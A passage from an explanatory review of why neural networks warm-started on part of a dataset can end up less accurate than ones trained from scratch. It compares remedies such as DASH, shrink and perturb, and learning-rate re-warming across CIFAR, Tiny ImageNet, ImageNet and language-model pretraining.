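### Shrinking weights by direction

Shin and colleagues designed their remedy, DASH (direction-aware shrinking), to imitate the ideal network. When new data arrives, DASH calculates the direction in which training on the data so far would move the weights. For each unit, it then calculates the cosine similarity between this direction and the unit's incoming weights. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they are opposed. DASH multiplies the unit's weights by the similarity or by a minimum λ, whichever is larger. With λ = 0.05, the weights of a unit with a similarity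 of 0.8 shrink to 80% of their size, and those of a unit with a similarity of −0.2 shrink to 5%.

The reasoning is that features recur in new images but memorised noise does not, so training keeps pushing a unit in the same direction only if the unit has learned a feature.

The test of DASH used a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. The images arrived in 50 equal parts, and after each arrival the network trained until it classified 99.9% of its training images correctly. Training used no augmentation, weight decay or learning-rate schedule.

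| Method | Final test accuracy | Updates in the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 9.57% | 3,388 |
| Cold start | 25.69% | 30,237 |
| Shrink and perturb | 34.34% | 13,815 |
| DASH | 46.11% | 8,341 |

DASH beat the cold start by 20 points with about a quarter of the updates in the last stage. But under the theory, forgetting noise should at best match a cold start, so most of this improvement must come from something else. Shin and colleagues suggest that a real network can strengthen features it has already learned, which their theoretical model does not allow. DASH looks useful for this simple recipe, but the result is weak evidence that memorised noise caused the warm start's loss.

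### Updates that are too small

Lyle and colleagues explain the loss by the effective learning rate, which is the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. In a network with normalisation layers, doubling the weights leaves the output almost unchanged. A given change to a doubled weight then affects the output half as much, so the gradient is half as large. With plain gradient descent, an update half as large on weights twice as large makes a quarter of the relative change. The effective learning rate is therefore

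η / ‖θ‖²

where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. For Adam, which largely cancels out the size of the gradient, it is η / ‖θ‖.

The effective learning rate tends to fall during the first phase of training because the weights tend to grow and the schedule usually reduces the learning rate η. If the weights double and the schedule divides η by 100, the effective learning rate falls to 1/200 of its starting value with Adam and 1/400 with plain gradient descent. The network can then fit new images by making small adjustments to its output without changing the features it learned from the small subset.

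Lyle and colleagues estimated how much this matters for a single ReLU unit, by treating an update as random. The probability that one update switches off an active unit is

½ − arctan(1/s) / π

where s is the size of the update relative to the weights. This is 25% for s = 1, 3.2% for s = 0.1 and 0.3% for s = 0.01. Real updates are not random, but the formula shows why small ones rarely change which units respond to an image.

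Their remedy has two parts. After every update, they rescale each layer's weights to their initial size, so that weight growth cannot lower the effective learning rate. When new data arrives, they raise the learning rate again and then gradually lower it, which they call re-warming. To test the remedy, they trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs and then on all of it for another 70. The final accuracy was the same in all three cases.

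Re-warming without rescaling closed less of the gap. The updates were about as large with and without rescaling, but when the weights were free to grow, the second phase changed the network's internal features noticeably less. Removing either part of the remedy lowered accuracy, and removing both lowered it most. The timing of the re-warming mattered much less, since five evenly spaced re-warmings also closed the gap even though the new data arrived halfway through the third cycle.

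The result has two limits. First, Lyle and colleagues' reference network also trained in two phases, both on the full dataset, so the comparison leaves out any harm that a first phase does even when no images are missing. Lee and colleagues found such harm on CIFAR-10. Second, when Lyle and colleagues gave different layers different learning rates, some versions closed the gap only if the second phase used a higher learning rate than any in the first. In one comparison, the gaps were smallest at ten times the original rate.

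A learning rate that high may work by erasing what the network learned first. The settings that closed the gap in Ash and Adams's search seemed to do the same.

Lyle and colleagues' work on grokking gave them reason to expect that old features remain changeable. In grokking, a network fits its training examples almost at once but does well on new ones only much later. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers below 117 and give the remainder after dividing by 117, using a fifth of all possible sums. With a low learning rate, it never learned the general rule. It did learn the rule when they raised the rate to 0.01 after several hundred thousand updates, but not when they raised it to 0.001. So at least in this task, a long period of memorisation did not permanently prevent the network from learning the rule.

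### Resetting the learning rate

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested the schedule more directly. Pawlak trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for a varying number of epochs, then on the full dataset for 160 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% every epoch, so it was about 0.03 after 40 epochs and 0.0014 after 140. When the rate kept falling after Pawlak added the other 49,000 images, the network ended up less accurate than one trained on the full dataset throughout, and a longer first phase lowered accuracy further. When Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 when adding those images, the gap disappeared.

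Restarting at a higher learning rate gave better final accuracy. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs widened the gap, because the ordinary schedule would still have been at about 0.05 or 0.03. This experiment shows that a falling schedule can cause a warm-start loss, because the network first saw most of its images when its learning rate was already low.

But a falling learning rate schedule cannot be the only cause. Ash and Adams kept the learning rate at 0.001 throughout, and so did Shin and colleagues in their ResNet-18 runs on Tiny ImageNet, where the warm start did worst. In those runs, only the growth of the weights could have lowered the effective learning rate.

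The evidence on weight growth is mixed. Oh and colleagues found that penalties on large weights generally made warm starts outperform an unpenalised cold start in smaller networks but gave no advantage in VGG-16. Lee and colleagues tested several possible predictors of the loss, including weight size, the share of active units and the variety of internal features, and none consistently tracked test accuracy. Shin and colleagues found no inactive units in their ResNet-18. These results don't rule out weight growth as an explanation, because weight size alone does not determine the effective learning rate, but they make it unlikely that weight growth explains every case.

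Lee and colleagues gave every network the same number of updates, so their experiments also show that the first subset matters when the schedule does not change. A first phase on the full CIFAR-10 dataset lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and one on a correctly labelled 10% lowered it by about 9.5. On Tiny ImageNet, the corresponding losses were about 1 point and 26 points. With that recipe, most of the loss came from having few images in the first phase. A different schedule might have recovered the accuracy, as Pawlak's did, but an unsuitable schedule would have lowered it much less if the first phase had used more images.

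### Critical learning periods

Some of the harm done early in training remains after the learning rate is reset. Achille, Rovere and Soatto found that a network trained on blurred images for long enough never fully caught up after it switched to clear ones. They called the early phase when this damage occurs a critical learning period. Pawlak reproduced the result by training a ResNet-18 on heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images and then on clear ones for 160 epochs. Resetting the learning rate greatly reduced the gap but did not quite remove it.

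Without a reset, training first on only 2% of the images (1,000 clear ones) did more harm than training first on the full set of pixelated images, but a reset completely repaired the harm from the small set. One possible reason is that the clear images still contain fine detail, which every pixelated image lacks. A network that has never seen detail may build its early layers around coarse patterns, which Pawlak, following Achille and colleagues, describes as hard to overwrite.

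The loss also depended on the kind of damage. At a moderate severity, changes in brightness or colour saturation did no measurable harm, Gaussian blur lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, and pixelation or random speckling lowered it by more than 2. Achille and colleagues had found that replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than degrading them. A network can't learn anything about the classes from pure noise, so it has fewer misleading features to overwrite.

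Pawlak also degraded the images of only some classes. The final network often confused those classes with the others, and re-warming the learning rate helped less than when all the images were degraded. This damage may not show in average accuracy, so tests of whether a reset has closed a gap should also compare accuracy for each class.

### Whether standard training removes the loss

*Revisiting Warm-Start Training*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that warm starts do not harm accuracy under standard training. It argues that earlier studies often left out ordinary techniques such as data augmentation. The paper reports the same result for networks trained from scratch, for fine-tuning and for foundation models (large general-purpose networks).

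The objection is reasonable, because many of the largest losses come from training recipes that left even the cold-started networks inaccurate. But Shin and colleagues also ran their 50-part experiment with a standard recipe of weight decay, random flips and crops, and a learning rate that returned to 0.1 at every stage and then fell in steps.

| Starting point | CIFAR-10, simple recipe | CIFAR-10, standard recipe | CIFAR-100, simple recipe | CIFAR-100, standard recipe |
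|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 67.32% | 94.73% | 35.52% | 75.98% |
| Warm | 63.53% | 94.35% | 25.12% | 74.10% |
| Shrink and perturb | 81.25% | 94.15% | 50.08% | 72.96% |
| DASH | 84.08% | 94.25% | 57.99% | 74.84% |

The standard recipe cut the gap between cold and warm starts from 3.8 points to 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and from 10.4 to 1.9 on CIFAR-100. The remaining gap is about as large as the variation between runs on CIFAR-10 but far larger on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gap averaged 3.1 points over all 50 stages, so it was wider at earlier stages. A standard recipe therefore removes most of the loss, but not always all of it.

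With the standard recipe, the remedies also lost their advantage over a plain warm start, except for DASH on CIFAR-100. Shrink and perturb did worse than a plain warm start on both datasets. Shin and colleagues tuned the settings for cold starts and did not retune DASH, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to it.

With the standard recipe, a warm-started network goes through a full schedule after every addition of data. It ends up almost as accurate as a cold-started one, but the warm start no longer saves training time, which is the main reason for using one. On CIFAR-100, the last stage took about 70,000 updates from a warm start and about 63,000 from a cold one, compared with 1,173 and 10,557 with the simple recipe.

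A reviewer of Ash and Adams's paper had already objected that a fixed learning rate of 0.001 could itself lead to poor accuracy and that the comparison needed a schedule. Ash and Adams replied with a new experiment in which a ResNet started with 100 CIFAR-10 images and received 10,000 more at a time, training for 350 epochs at each stage with the standard schedule. A gap between warm and cold starts remained, and shrink and perturb closed it. This is evidence that the schedule alone does not explain the loss. However, starting with 100 images is extreme, and their reply did not mention augmentation, the technique that *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* singles out.

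Lee and colleagues also found a loss with augmentation after the harshest first phase they tested, with a gap of 23.6 points on Tiny ImageNet. But half of the labels in that phase were random, and few real datasets are like that. They didn't use augmentation when they tested small, correctly labelled subsets. Their learning rate for the ResNet was also just 0.001, though they used a different optimiser from Pawlak's, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. These results show that augmentation doesn't always remove the loss, but they don't show how large the loss would be with clean labels and a strong schedule.

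### ImageNet in ten parts

Shen, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Step Out and Seek Around*, give the best evidence on a large dataset. They split ImageNet at random into ten equal parts and trained a ResNet-50 in stages, adding one part at each stage and keeping all the earlier images. Every stage used the same training recipe and restarted the learning-rate schedule.

| Share of ImageNet available | Cold start | Warm start | Shrink and perturb |
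|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61.11% | 59.96% | 61.64% |
| 40% | 70.12% | 69.22% | 70.58% |
| 60% | 73.71% | 73.43% | 74.18% |
| 80% | 75.97% | 76.20% | 76.42% |
| 100% | 77.30% | 77.61% | 77.83% |

The warm start was more than a point behind at first, caught up at about 80% of the data and finished slightly ahead. This fits both sides of the dispute, because there was a small loss while data was scarce, even with a full schedule at every stage, and none once data was plentiful. Each new part was also a smaller share of the total than the one before, so the late warm starts had already seen most of their training images, which is the condition in which Lee and colleagues found the least harm.

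By the end, however, the warm-started network had trained for much longer. If the cold start and every warm-started stage ran for the same number of epochs, the warm-started network had processed 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 parts of the data for every 10 the cold start processed, or 5.5 times as many images. A cold start trained for 5.5 times as long might have matched it. The final lead of 0.3 points therefore shows that repeated warm starts did no lasting harm in this setting, but not that warm starts are better.

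Keeping the old images affected accuracy much more than the choice of starting weights did. When Shen and colleagues discarded each part of the data after training on it, the warm start finished at 59.91% accuracy, nearly 18 points below the version that kept all the images.

### Continued pretraining of language models

Developers of language models often continue training an existing model on new text because starting again is very expensive. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues with models of 405 million and 10 billion weights. Ibrahim and colleagues raised the learning rate again when they introduced the new text, and mixed in a small amount of the original text. The models learned from the new text and got only negligibly worse on the original.

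This is encouraging for re-warming, which worked on much larger networks than the ResNets. But the result measures how much the models forgot, while a warm-start loss is how far a network falls short of one trained on all the data from the start, so a developer could have either problem without the other.

Both main explanations give some reason to expect a smaller warm-start loss in language models. When text is abundant, a model usually passes over its corpus once or a few times and never fits all of it, so it has less opportunity to memorise. If the first corpus is large, the model also has fewer poor features to overwrite. Han and colleagues tested a small GPT model and found that a cold start did no better than a warm one. The available results suggest that the loss in language models is modest when the first phase is large, but there are few direct comparisons with cold starts.

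### Planting a feature and controlling the updates

Researchers could test the memorisation model by adding a small coloured mark, different for each class, to between 10 and 250 of the 500 training images per class in CIFAR-100, so that they know how often the feature occurs. They would then test the networks on images in which the mark is the only clue to the class. A cold-started network should learn the marks once enough images carry them. If Shin and colleagues' counting rule is right, a network that starts on half the images should need up to twice as many marked images as the cold-started one, while a network that starts on a tenth should need only about 11% more. If the network that starts on a tenth needs the most marked images, the rule is wrong.

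To test whether small updates cause the loss, the researchers would combine each starting subset (10%, 50% and 100%) with three treatments in the second phase: keeping the low learning rate, resetting it to its initial value, or resetting it and also holding the weights at their initial size. Running each pairing with and without augmentation gives 18 combinations, or 90 runs with five random seeds each. If small updates are the cause, the third treatment should close the gap for every subset, even without augmentation. If the loss is an artefact, it should disappear for every subset when augmentation and a reset schedule are both present.

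Each combination would need its own cold start with the same treatment and separately tuned settings, because most of these techniques also help cold starts. The researchers would also need to record how many updates each warm start took and how similar its final weights were to those from the first phase. If a warm start needs as many updates as a cold start to match it, and keeps almost nothing of its earlier weights, it has in effect trained from scratch.
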